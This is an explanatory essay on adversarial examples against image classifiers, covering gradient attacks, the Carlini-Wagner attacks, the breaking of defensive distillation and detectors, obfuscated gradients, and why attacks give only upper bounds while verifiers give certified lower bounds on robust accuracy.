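# Adversarial examples and robustness evaluation: why attacks on neural networks need to be paired with formal guarantees

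## What a claim of robustness says, and why an attack cannot prove it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it, although the network classified the original correctly. The best-known cases are images that a network puts in the wrong class after a few faint changes to the pixels. The problem also extends to malware detection. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that an attacker defeats the purpose of a malware detector if they can alter a malicious file slightly and have the detector classify it as harmless.

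Researchers test a network's robustness with attacks, which search for adversarial examples, and verifiers, which try to prove that none exist within a stated limit. Many published claims of robustness have rested on attacks that found nothing, which is weaker evidence than it looks because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist.

### Classifiers, margins and budgets

A classifier assigns a list of numbers x to one of several classes. For a greyscale image, each number is the brightness of one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network works in layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by learned weights and applies a non-linear function, often ReLU(t) = max(t, 0). The last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. Softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, which people read as probabilities. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order,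 so the same class has the highest score before and after it is applied.

The margin m(x) is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. The network's answer is correct if the margin is positive and wrong if it is negative. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the margin to calculate how much change a network can withstand.

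Three norms are commonly used to measure the size of a change. L0 counts the coordinates that differ (for images, the altered pixels), L2 is Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single coordinate. The same change can have very different sizes under the three norms. For example, brightening every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.1 measures 784 in L0, 2.8 in L2 and 0.1 in L∞, while turning one pixel from black to white has size 1 in all three. Carlini and Wagner conceded that none of these norms matches human perception perfectly, so a limit on the norm only approximates the requirement that two images look the same.

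A threat model states which norm applies, how much change the attacker may make (the perturbation budget, ε) and what the attacker knows. Researchers studying attacks often assume a white-box attacker, who knows the network's full design and weights. Carlini and Wagner thought this assumption realistic as well as cautious, because an attacker who can only query a network can train a substitute, attack that, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the original.

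Most of the experiments use one of three image collections. MNIST contains 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

### How attacks search

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image x, they wanted to find the closest image x′ in L2 distance that the network would assign to a chosen wrong class. This was too hard to solve directly, so they instead minimised the sum of c·‖x − x′‖² and a loss that falls as the network's output moves towards the chosen class. They repeated the search for different values of c and kept the closest x′ that the network assigned to that class. On some datasets, including ImageNet, people could not tell the altered images from the originals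 by eye. An example made for one network also often fooled others with a different architecture or different training data.

A much cheaper attack followed from an attempt at explanation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from a linear score, the weighted sum w·x. If each coordinate may move by at most ε, the most damaging change adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. The score then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. On a 784-pixel image with ε = 0.1 that is about 78 times the average absolute weight, although no pixel has moved by more than 0.1. A network is not linear, but its gradient gives a linear approximation near x, and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the same recipe to it:

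x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

L is the training loss for the correct class y, usually cross-entropy, which is small when the correct class scores well above the others and large when another class scores higher. With two classes, cross-entropy equals log(1 + exp(−m(x))).

For a two-class linear model, FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation within an L∞ budget. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on such a model that classified 3s and 7s, and at ε = 0.25 the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For a deeper network, FGSM tries a single step in one direction, and the resulting perturbation may not be the worst one. That step still often worked. At the same budget, a maxout network, whose units are piecewise linear, misclassified 89.4% of the attacked MNIST images.

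Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead of one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. For L∞, Π clips each coordinate to within ε of its original value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied how reliable the search is by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, though they allowed that isolated points with a far higher loss might exist.

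PGD is still the usual baseline. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) needed a median of three steps to fool an undefended ImageNet network at ε = 4/255, though some images take thousands. They also found that unsuccessful runs commonly get stuck in a loop. The search steps out of the allowed region, the projection returns it to a point it has already visited, and the same steps repeat forever. Their program stops when it detects a loop, because that run can never succeed. The loop doesn't show that no adversarial example exists, since a run with a different starting point or step size may still find one.

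### Training against attacks

The obvious remedy is to train the network on adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues had tried this, but their search was too slow to repeat throughout training. FGSM is fast enough, so Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the average of the ordinary loss and the loss on new FGSM examples generated throughout training. This reduced error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

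Mądry and colleagues gave adversarial training its general form. The trainer looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where S is the set of allowed changes and E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem and the outer minimisation is the trainer's. If the true inner maximum were close to zero, no allowed change could fool the network, by definition. PGD, however, only supplies some change with a high loss, with no proof that it is the highest. Their best MNIST network kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they ran, and their CIFAR-10 network 46%. When they go on to speak of "guaranteed robustness", the guarantee depends on the conjecture about gradient attacks.

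*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) states that the loss an attack achieves is at most the true worst-case loss, which is at most the loss implied by a verifier's bound. Adversarial training lowers the loss an attack achieves, but it may not lower the true worst-case loss.

### Why a failed search settles nothing

For a given input x, its correct class, a norm and a budget ε, a network is robust at x if m(x′) > 0 for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. A single allowed input with a negative margin refutes a claim of robustness. An attack that tries ten thousand inputs without success does not prove the claim, because it has checked only a tiny fraction of the allowed inputs. A CIFAR-10 picture, for example, has 3,072 colour values. If each can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are up to 3^3072 allowed pictures,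 a number with 1,466 digits.

A failed PGD attack is some evidence of robustness, because PGD follows the gradient instead of picking inputs at random. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the gradient leads towards adversarial examples for this particular network, which the failed search does not measure.

In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot explain that when testing finds n inputs that cause failure, the engineer learns that at least n exist, but security requires showing that at most n exist. They recall Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing shows the presence of bugs and never their absence.

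The same asymmetry applies to distances. The minimum adversarial distance of x is the size of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify it. An attack that succeeds with a change of size d shows that this distance is at most d, so a weak attack, which finds only larger changes, makes the network look more robust than it is. A verifier that proves robustness up to ε shows that the distance is at least ε, and this proof is called a certificate for x. A weak verifier makes the network look less robust than it is, provided the verifier is sound, meaning that its claims of robustness are always true.

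Carlini and Wagner drew this distinction in 2016 and chose to work on attacks. They wrote that proof was the sound approach but substantially harder to carry out, and that every attempt up to then had needed approximations. They also acknowledged that if the attacks are weak and often fail, the upper bound may be useless, so they built stronger attacks.

Proving robustness is still slow because finding the smallest margin over the allowed region is NP-hard, and no known method does it quickly for every network. A complete verifier, which can prove every true property given enough time, may take exponentially longer as the network grows. Faster verifiers replace the network with a relaxation, a simpler over-estimate of what it can output, and so fail to certify some inputs that are robust. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that,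 for ten MNIST images and networks with ordinary or adversarial training, PGD succeeded at distances 1.5 to 5 times the certified distances.

### From single inputs to accuracy

Papers usually report a percentage over a test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed change. Researchers want to know robust accuracy but usually can't compute it exactly, so they bound it from above and below with two numbers they can measure.

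Let V be the set of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and a verifier has certified, R the set on which the network is truly robust, and A the set that it still classifies correctly after a given attack. If the verifier is sound, every input in V is also in R. Every input in R withstands all allowed changes, including whichever ones the attack tried, so it is also in A. Dividing the sizes of the three sets by the number of test inputs gives

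certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

The chain holds only if all three numbers refer to the same network, test inputs and threat model. Adding sound verifiers or attacks can narrow the range but never widen it. An input counts as certified if any one of the verifiers certifies it, so more verifiers can raise the lower bound. More attacks can lower the upper bound, because an input stops counting toward A once any of them breaks it.

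Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, derive the same interval and give a case where combining verifiers helped. On one MNIST network, a verifier that needs less computation certified 14% of the inputs. One that needs more certified only 22%, partly because it often failed to finish its calculation. Together they certified 36%. The upper bound on robust accuracy was 48%, which leaves 12% of the inputs undecided, with neither a successful attack nor a proof of safety.

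Papers use "empirical robust accuracy" for two different quantities. Maleki and colleagues use it for the certified share, which is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) uses it for accuracy against a fixed set of attacks, which is an upper bound.

### A network with one input

All of this fits in a network small enough to solve by hand. It has one input x, which may be any real number, two ReLU units and two classes. Its margin is

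m(x) = 1 + ReLU(x − 0.25) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

and the clean input is x = 0, where the margin is 1 and the answer is correct. With a single coordinate, L2 and L∞ distance from the clean input are both just |x|. The two ReLU units switch on at 0.25 and 0.5, which cuts the line into three pieces.

| Range of x | m(x) | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.75 + x | +1 |
| above 0.5 | 2.75 − 3x | −3 |

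The margin is at least 1 on the first two pieces, so every adversarial example lies on the third. There the margin is 2.75 − 3x, which reaches zero at x = 11/12, where the two classes tie. The network is wrong at any larger x, so the minimum adversarial distance is 11/12, about 0.917.

An attacker with a budget of ε = 1 can reach x = 1, where the margin is −0.25, so adversarial examples exist within the budget. FGSM misses them because the margin is flat around the clean input, x = 0. The gradient of the loss is zero there, so its sign is also zero and the attack returns the input unchanged. PGD started from the clean input also stays there, however many steps it runs.

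Starting PGD at a random point between −1 and 1 helps. It succeeds from any start above 0.5, where the gradient moves it right, towards the failure. From a start between 0.25 and 0.5 the gradient moves it left, away from the failure, and on the flat piece it does not move. A random start therefore succeeds with probability 1/4. Ten independent starts all fail about 5.6% of the time, and the measured accuracy under attack is then 100%, even though the network's robust accuracy at this budget is zero.

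A proof does not depend on finding an input that fails. The margin starts at 1 and never falls faster than 3 per unit of x, so it cannot reach zero within a distance of 1/3. This certificate is valid but loose. Together with the failure at x = 1, it places the minimum adversarial distance between 1/3 and 1.

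## The Carlini-Wagner attack and the fall of defensive distillation

PGD fails when it starts from the clean input of the one-input network because the gradient there is zero. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues described defensive distillation, a training method that had nearly the same effect on real image classifiers. It cut one attack's success rate on MNIST from about 95% to under 0.5%. Within a year, Carlini and Wagner had built attacks that succeeded on every image they tried against networks trained this way.

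### Training one network on another's probabilities

Distillation began as a way to compress networks. A large network labels the training images with its own probabilities, and a smaller network learns to reproduce those probabilities. These soft labels carry more information than ordinary labels. A badly written 7 might receive 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1, which shows that it resembles both digits.

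The method uses a softmax with an extra constant T, the temperature:

softmax(z, T)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

With T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. If three classes have logits 5, 1 and 0, the first gets a probability of 0.976 at T = 1 and 0.343 at T = 100.

Defensive distillation keeps both networks the same size and has four steps:

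1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature such as 20 or 100.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and keep its probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the soft labels, again at that temperature.
4. Use the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

Papernot and colleagues reasoned that attacks rely on how strongly the output responds to each input value. The derivative of the softmax output contains a factor of 1/T, so they expected training at a high temperature to produce a smoother network that is harder to attack. Step 4 removes that factor, but they argued that the smoothness would remain because the weights no longer change. They added that this argument needed further formal analysis.

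They tested the method with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), an L0 attack that repeatedly picks the most influential pixels and changes them by a large amount. An attempt failed if it had not succeeded after changing 112 values. They took 100 test images from each dataset and tried to make the network misclassify each image as each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 900 attempts per network.

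| Temperature in training | JSMA success, MNIST | JSMA success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The average share of an MNIST image that JSMA had to alter rose from 1.55% to 13.79% at T = 20, which Papernot and colleagues reported as an increase in robustness. The rise could also mean that JSMA had become worse at finding nearby examples. They doubted this because they regarded existing attacks as approximately optimal against any network. They also wrote that even an attacker who knew about the defence would have no clear way to adapt.

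### Why the gradients vanished

Papernot and colleagues found that at a distillation temperature of T = 100, the average gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. They took this as evidence of a smoother network.

A simpler explanation is that the softmax divides the logits by T during training, so the network learns logits about T times larger to reach the same probabilities. When the temperature goes back to 1, these large logits enter the softmax undivided. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

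With two classes, the slope of cross-entropy with respect to the margin m has size 1/(1 + exp(m)), which is 0.018 for a margin of 4 and about 10⁻¹⁷⁴ for a margin of 400. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero, so the computed gradient is exactly zero once the margin passes about 104, and FGSM leaves the image unchanged.

Large logits do not remove adversarial examples. Multiplying every logit of an ordinary network by 100 leaves the same logit highest for every input, so every adversarial example is still adversarial. The minimum adversarial distance of the one-input network would still be 11/12. Distillation does more than rescale the logits, because the second network learns from different labels, but rescaling alone is enough to make the gradients vanish.

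### Two reports in July 2016

In the three-page note *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) repaired an existing attack, JSMA. JSMA has two versions, and both fail on distilled networks. Papernot and colleagues had used the version that takes gradients of the softmax output, which vanish in these networks.

The original version of JSMA uses gradients of the logits, which do not vanish, but it treats every logit as equally important. Raising a logit from −100 to −90 leaves that class with a probability of practically zero, whereas lowering the top logit from 10 to 0 can change the predicted class. JSMA will reject a pixel that raises the target class's logit by 10 if the same pixel raises another class's logit by 15, even when that other class's probability stays practically zero. Distillation makes this flaw much worse by enlarging all the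 logits.

Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the logits by T before the softmax and taking the gradient of the result. They also simplified the rule for scoring pixels and chose pixels one at a time instead of in pairs. Against an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the repaired attack reached the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded for 86% of images and changed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner warned that this comparison was not entirely fair, since they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

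Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported a new success for the defence in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, dated 19 July. They ran FGSM with ε = 0.3 on all 10,000 MNIST test images. The attack succeeded 88.03% of the time against an ordinary network and less than 1.5% of the time against one distilled at T = 100. Their report does not cite the note, which had come out earlier that month.

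Both sets of results can be true, because FGSM can miss adversarial examples that the repaired JSMA finds. The defence still resisted FGSM when the attack used logits divided by T, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why.

### The L2 attack

A repaired JSMA was enough to refute one defence. For evaluating others, Carlini and Wagner wanted attacks that find the smallest possible change, and they built one for each of the three norms in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The L2 attack is the basis of the other two. Given an image x and a target class t, it looks for a change δ that solves

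minimise ‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

This has the same shape as the search by Szegedy and colleagues. The main difference is f, which Carlini and Wagner computed from the logits Z instead of the probabilities:

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The inner difference is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. It is positive while another class leads and negative once the target leads. The constant κ sets how large a lead the attack tries to reach. With κ = 0, f stops falling as soon as the target ties the highest other class, and the attack can then focus on shrinking the change to the input. With κ = 20, f keeps falling until the target leads by 20. The formula has no softmax, so large logits can't flatten it.

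The attack writes each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel stays in the valid range of 0 to 1. The search uses Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent.

If the constant c is too small, the distance term dominates and the image never reaches the target class. If c is too large, the first steps go straight towards the target class and the attack changes the image more than necessary. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but less efficiently. Carlini and Wagner used a binary search to find the smallest c that works. The resulting change was within 5% of the change from the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

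The one-input network shows how c affects the attack. With two classes and κ = 0, f is the margin, or zero if the margin is negative. Above x = 0.5, the attack therefore minimises x² + c(2.75 − 3x) until the margin reaches zero. The slope of this expression is 2x − 3c. With c = 0.5, a search that starts above 0.5 fails because it settles at x = 0.75, where the margin is still 0.5. With any c above 11/18, or about 0.61, it reaches x = 11/12, the minimum adversarial distance. A search from the clean input never moves, whatever c is, because the logits themselves are flat there, so removing the softmax does not eliminate every cause of zero gradients.

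Random restarts help with such dead ends. The attack draws several starting points from a ball around the original image. The ball's radius is the distance from that image to the closest adversarial example found so far.

The last step rounds the brightness values to whole numbers from 0 to 255, because image files store them that way. Rounding can undo a very small change. When it does, the attack adjusts one pixel at a time until the rounded image fools the network again. This search never failed in Carlini and Wagner's tests. Most earlier work had ignored the issue, which mattered little when attacks changed pixels by 10%.

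### Seven objectives and three ways to keep pixels valid

Carlini and Wagner chose f by experiment. They compared seven candidates on 1,000 instances, with 20 steps of binary search for c and 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each c. These are the MNIST results for a randomly chosen target class, with the tanh method:

| Objective | Mean L2 change | Success |
|---|---|---|
| f1: cross-entropy for the target class | 4.35 | 100% |
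| f2: gap between probabilities | 3.22 | 44% |
| f3: smoothed version of f2 | 3.47 | 44% |
| f4: how far the target's probability is below 0.5 | 4.03 | 55% |
| f5: a logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% |
| f6: gap between logits | 3.47 | 100% |
| f7: smoothed version of f6 | 3.53 | 100% |

The means include only successful attacks, so the low figure for f2 reflects the easier half of the cases. The attack uses f6, with κ added.

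Carlini and Wagner write that the best and worst objectives differ in quality by a factor of three, and that the worst is cross-entropy, until then the usual choice. Their results support the first claim better than the second. Cross-entropy never failed and needed changes about 25% larger than f6 did. The objectives based on raw probabilities did worse, with f2, f3 and f4 failing on about half of the instances. Another part of the results, for the easiest target class and a different way of keeping pixels valid, does show a threefold difference, but it is between f4 at 6.52 and f6 at 2.18.

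Carlini and Wagner's explanation again involves the softmax, this time in undefended networks. Along a straight line from an image to its adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly. Its probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, almost flat near the original image and steep near the adversarial example. They measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ at the start of the line and 2⁻¹ at the end. A value of c large enough to move the search away from the original image is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large near the adversarial example. With f4, the attack needed an average c of a million.

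They also apply this argument to cross-entropy, where it fits less well. Taking the logarithm of a tiny probability undoes most of the flattening, unless the probability has already rounded to zero, as it does in a distilled network. This is probably why cross-entropy succeeded every time on the ordinary network.

The method for keeping pixels valid mattered much less. Besides tanh, Carlini and Wagner tried clipping the image after every step and building the clipping into the objective. With f6, the mean changes were 3.47 for tanh, 3.41 for clipping after each step and 4.11 for clipping inside the objective. The last method can get stuck when a pixel drifts far outside the valid range, because the gradient there is zero.

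### The L0 and L∞ versions

Gradient descent can't minimise a count of altered pixels, so the L0 attack works by elimination. It runs the L2 attack, finds the pixel whose change contributed least to the misclassification, and permanently resets that pixel to its original value. It repeats this on the remaining pixels until the L2 attack finds no adversarial example. JSMA, by contrast, starts with an empty set and adds pixels. For random targets on MNIST, the L0 attack changed 16 pixels on average, and the better version of JSMA changed 45.

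The L∞ norm is hard to minimise by gradient descent because it depends only on the largest change. Descent shrinks one pixel's change while another grows, then does the reverse. The attack therefore penalises every change above a threshold τ, which starts at 1. It lowers τ by 10% each time all the changes fall below τ, and stops when they no longer do.

All three attacks succeeded on every image tested against ordinary MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. On ImageNet, the L∞ attack could produce any desired label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, which is invisible to people. The L0 and L2 attacks needed changes 2 to 10 times smaller than those of the best earlier attacks. The L∞ attack's changes were about the same size as those of earlier attacks, but it succeeded more often.

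The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack takes far more computation than DeepFool, an earlier L2 attack that treats the network as linear at each step. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) counted about 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes per image for the Carlini-Wagner attack on one ImageNet network, compared with about 7 forward and 37 backward passes for DeepFool. With default settings and no target class, the Carlini-Wagner attack found smaller changes than DeepFool on MNIST, but larger ones on CIFAR-10 and on all three ImageNet networks they tried.

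Implementations of the same attack often give different results. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks in *AttackBench* and found that these differences can be significant. By their account, the gap between logits is still one of the three losses that most attacks use. Exact verifiers later made it possible to measure how close the Carlini-Wagner attack comes to the true minimum.

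### The attacks on distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with defensive distillation at T = 100, the setting that had been hardest to attack. Every earlier attack they tried failed. Their own three succeeded on 100% of images. The average changes for a random target class were:

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
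|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

They concluded that distillation adds almost no value. That is fair for MNIST but a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the L2 and L∞ changes nearly doubled. Even so, an L2 change of 0.60 spread evenly over 3,072 colour values is only about 0.011 each, or fewer than three of the 255 brightness steps. Both figures are also upper bounds, so the true minimum distance may not have grown at all.

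The temperature experiment is the clearest evidence that the original measurements were misleading. Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell steeply as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. With the L2 attack, however, temperature had no visible effect on the mean distance between the original images and the adversarial examples (the correlation was −0.05).

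A second attack avoids the distilled network's gradients by making adversarial examples on an undefended network and transferring them to the distilled one. Carlini and Wagner suspected that examples the first network misclassified with high confidence would transfer more often, and they used κ to control that confidence. They first tested transfer between two ordinary networks trained on separate halves of the MNIST data. The share of examples that transferred rose steadily with κ and reached nearly 100% at κ = 20. When the second network was distilled, the share reached 100% only at κ = 40. Distillation made transfer harder but did not prevent it. They recommended testing any new defence this way as well as attacking it directly, because transfer works even when a defence blocks gradients completely.

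Brendel and colleagues independently tested defensive distillation with their Boundary Attack, which uses only the class that the network outputs. It starts from a heavily altered image that the network already misclassifies, then takes random steps towards the original and keeps those that leave the image misclassified. The attack succeeded on their distilled networks, where FGSM had failed. The median L2 distance between the original images and the altered ones it found was about 1.1 times as large as on ordinary networks for MNIST and 1.5 times for CIFAR-10.

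Attacks on the logits, examples transferred from another network, and a search that never computes a gradient all find adversarial examples close to the original images. So distillation had removed the gradient signal that older attacks followed, but not the misclassified inputs. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) called this effect gradient masking, and many later defences failed in the same way. In their July note, Carlini and Wagner had advised designers to ask why an attack fails before crediting the defence, since the reason may be superficial.

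In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel, two of the defence's inventors, accepted that transfer attacks and optimisation attacks like Carlini and Wagner's could evade it. They attributed the success of the optimisation attacks to gradient masking. They proposed a variant that keeps the temperature at 1 and adds an extra class for suspicious inputs. On MNIST, it withstood many attacks that made small changes to the input, but a Carlini-Wagner style attack still succeeded at some confidence settings. They considered a formal proof of robustness infeasible for such networks at the time, so the evidence for the variant, like that for the original, was experimental.

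Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, still describe the originally reported fall from 95% to less than 0.5% as a "remarkable improvement", and their entry on defensive distillation does not mention that the defence was later broken.

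## How defences passed their own tests and then failed

Defensive distillation passed its original tests because it flattened the gradients that the attacks followed. Many later defences passed their tests for similar reasons. Between 2017 and 2020, three studies re-tested 32 published methods with attacks chosen or built for each one, and circumvented 30 of them. The two that withstood the attacks were both forms of adversarial training.

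### Ten detectors

By 2017 some researchers had switched from trying to classify adversarial examples correctly to trying to detect and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers with their L2 attack. They considered an attacker who did not know about the detector, one who knew the detector and its weights, and one who knew only how the defender had trained it.

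Six of the ten detectors were significantly less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker did not know about them. Some designers had relied on weak attacks such as FGSM and JSMA. A detector by Metzen and colleagues, which reads the inner layers of the classifier, caught 99% of the examples those attacks produced. Against the L2 attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and rejected 28% of ordinary images. They found this detector very hard to train, so their version may account for part of the drop. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors because the designers had not released their code.

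An attacker who knows about the detector needs an image that fools both the detector and the classifier. Carlini and Wagner merged the two into one classifier with an extra class for rejected images. The ordinary classes keep their logits, and the extra class gets the highest ordinary logit multiplied by (d + 1), where d is the detector's score, which is positive when it rejects the image. As long as the highest ordinary logit is positive, the extra class has the highest logit exactly when the detector rejects the image. An image that the merged network puts in an ordinary wrong class therefore fools both parts, and the L2 attack can search for one in the usual way. Against a detector by Gong and colleagues, the attack always succeeded on MNIST, with a mean L2 change of 2.31, compared with 2.05 without the detector.

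This is an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence it targets. Carlini and Wagner concluded that under adaptive attacks, five of the detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

One detector relied on a quirk of MNIST. Hendrycks and Gimpel had noticed that adversarial images differ from natural ones in their last principal components, the directions in which natural images vary least. On MNIST, these directions lie mostly in the border pixels, which are almost always black. Typical attacks brighten these pixels slightly, but an attacker can leave them unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the difference between natural and adversarial images disappeared.

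The strongest of the ten defences runs the network 30 times, each time with a different random set of units switched off (a technique called dropout), and rejects the image if the predictions vary too much. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples in Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, which used a merged classifier. Because the measure of variation uses softmax probabilities, no single value of the attack's constant c suited the whole search. Carlini and Wagner then looked for images that several fixed copies of the network, each with different units switched off, would all put in the target class. That worked 98% of the time.

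The mean change rose to 3.68 on MNIST, which people can begin to notice. On CIFAR-10 it grew about fivefold, to 1.1, but stayed imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner called this the only defence in the study that was "not completely broken". If they had stopped after their first attempt, the defence would have looked much stronger than it is.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied defences that interfere with the gradient. They examined the nine papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that argued for robustness against a white-box attacker without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially.

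Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where a defence's design makes gradient masking, the effect seen in distilled networks, unavoidable. They found three kinds and proposed a way to overcome each.

**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds the input of the one-input network to the nearest 0.1. Both 0.72 and 0.73 round to 0.7, so moving x from one to the other changes nothing, and the derivative of the rounding step is zero. A program computes the gradient by working backwards through the network and multiplying the derivatives of the steps, so a single zero makes the whole product zero.

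The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence in the forward pass, but in the backward pass it replaces the step whose gradient is unusable with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Rounding barely changes its input, so the identity function, with derivative 1, can replace it. At x = 0.72 the attack then gets the network's slope at 0.7, which is −3, and moves right, towards the failure. The gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Using the smooth function in both passes works much worse or not at all, because the attack is then optimised against a different network.

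**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that make random choices each time they classify an image. A gradient computed for one set of choices may be useless for the next. Attackers can address this with Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws at every step of the attack and works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients.

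Xie and colleagues defended ImageNet classifiers by randomly resizing and padding each image, with more than 12,000 possible combinations. The strongest attack they tested used a small fixed set of these combinations and left accuracy at 32.8%. They dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Expectation over transformation (EOT) avoids this problem by sampling combinations at each step, and it reduced accuracy to 0%.

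**Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defence runs a long computation before classifying, such as an optimisation loop that cleans the image. The gradient passes through so many steps that it shrinks towards zero or grows extremely large. An attacker can avoid this by re-parameterising, which means writing the image x as h(z) and searching over z instead of x. The attacker chooses h to produce only images that the cleaning step would leave unchanged, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop.

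Defense-GAN, for example, replaces each digit with the nearest image that a generator network can produce, then classifies that image. Athalye and colleagues used re-parameterisation to search among the generator's own images and found adversarial examples every time, at a little under one and a half times the usual distance. But Defense-GAN finds the nearest image only approximately, and the errors made this attack fail in practice. BPDA then succeeded 45% of the time. They also used BPDA on PixelDefend, the other defence with this problem. Re-parameterisation therefore showed that the principle behind Defense-GAN was unsound, but it did not break either defence as built.

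These results are for each method without added adversarial training. The perturbation budgets and norms differ between rows, so the results can't be used to rank the defences.

| Method | Data | Gradient problem | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 5% |
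| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training (Na and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | None found | 15% |

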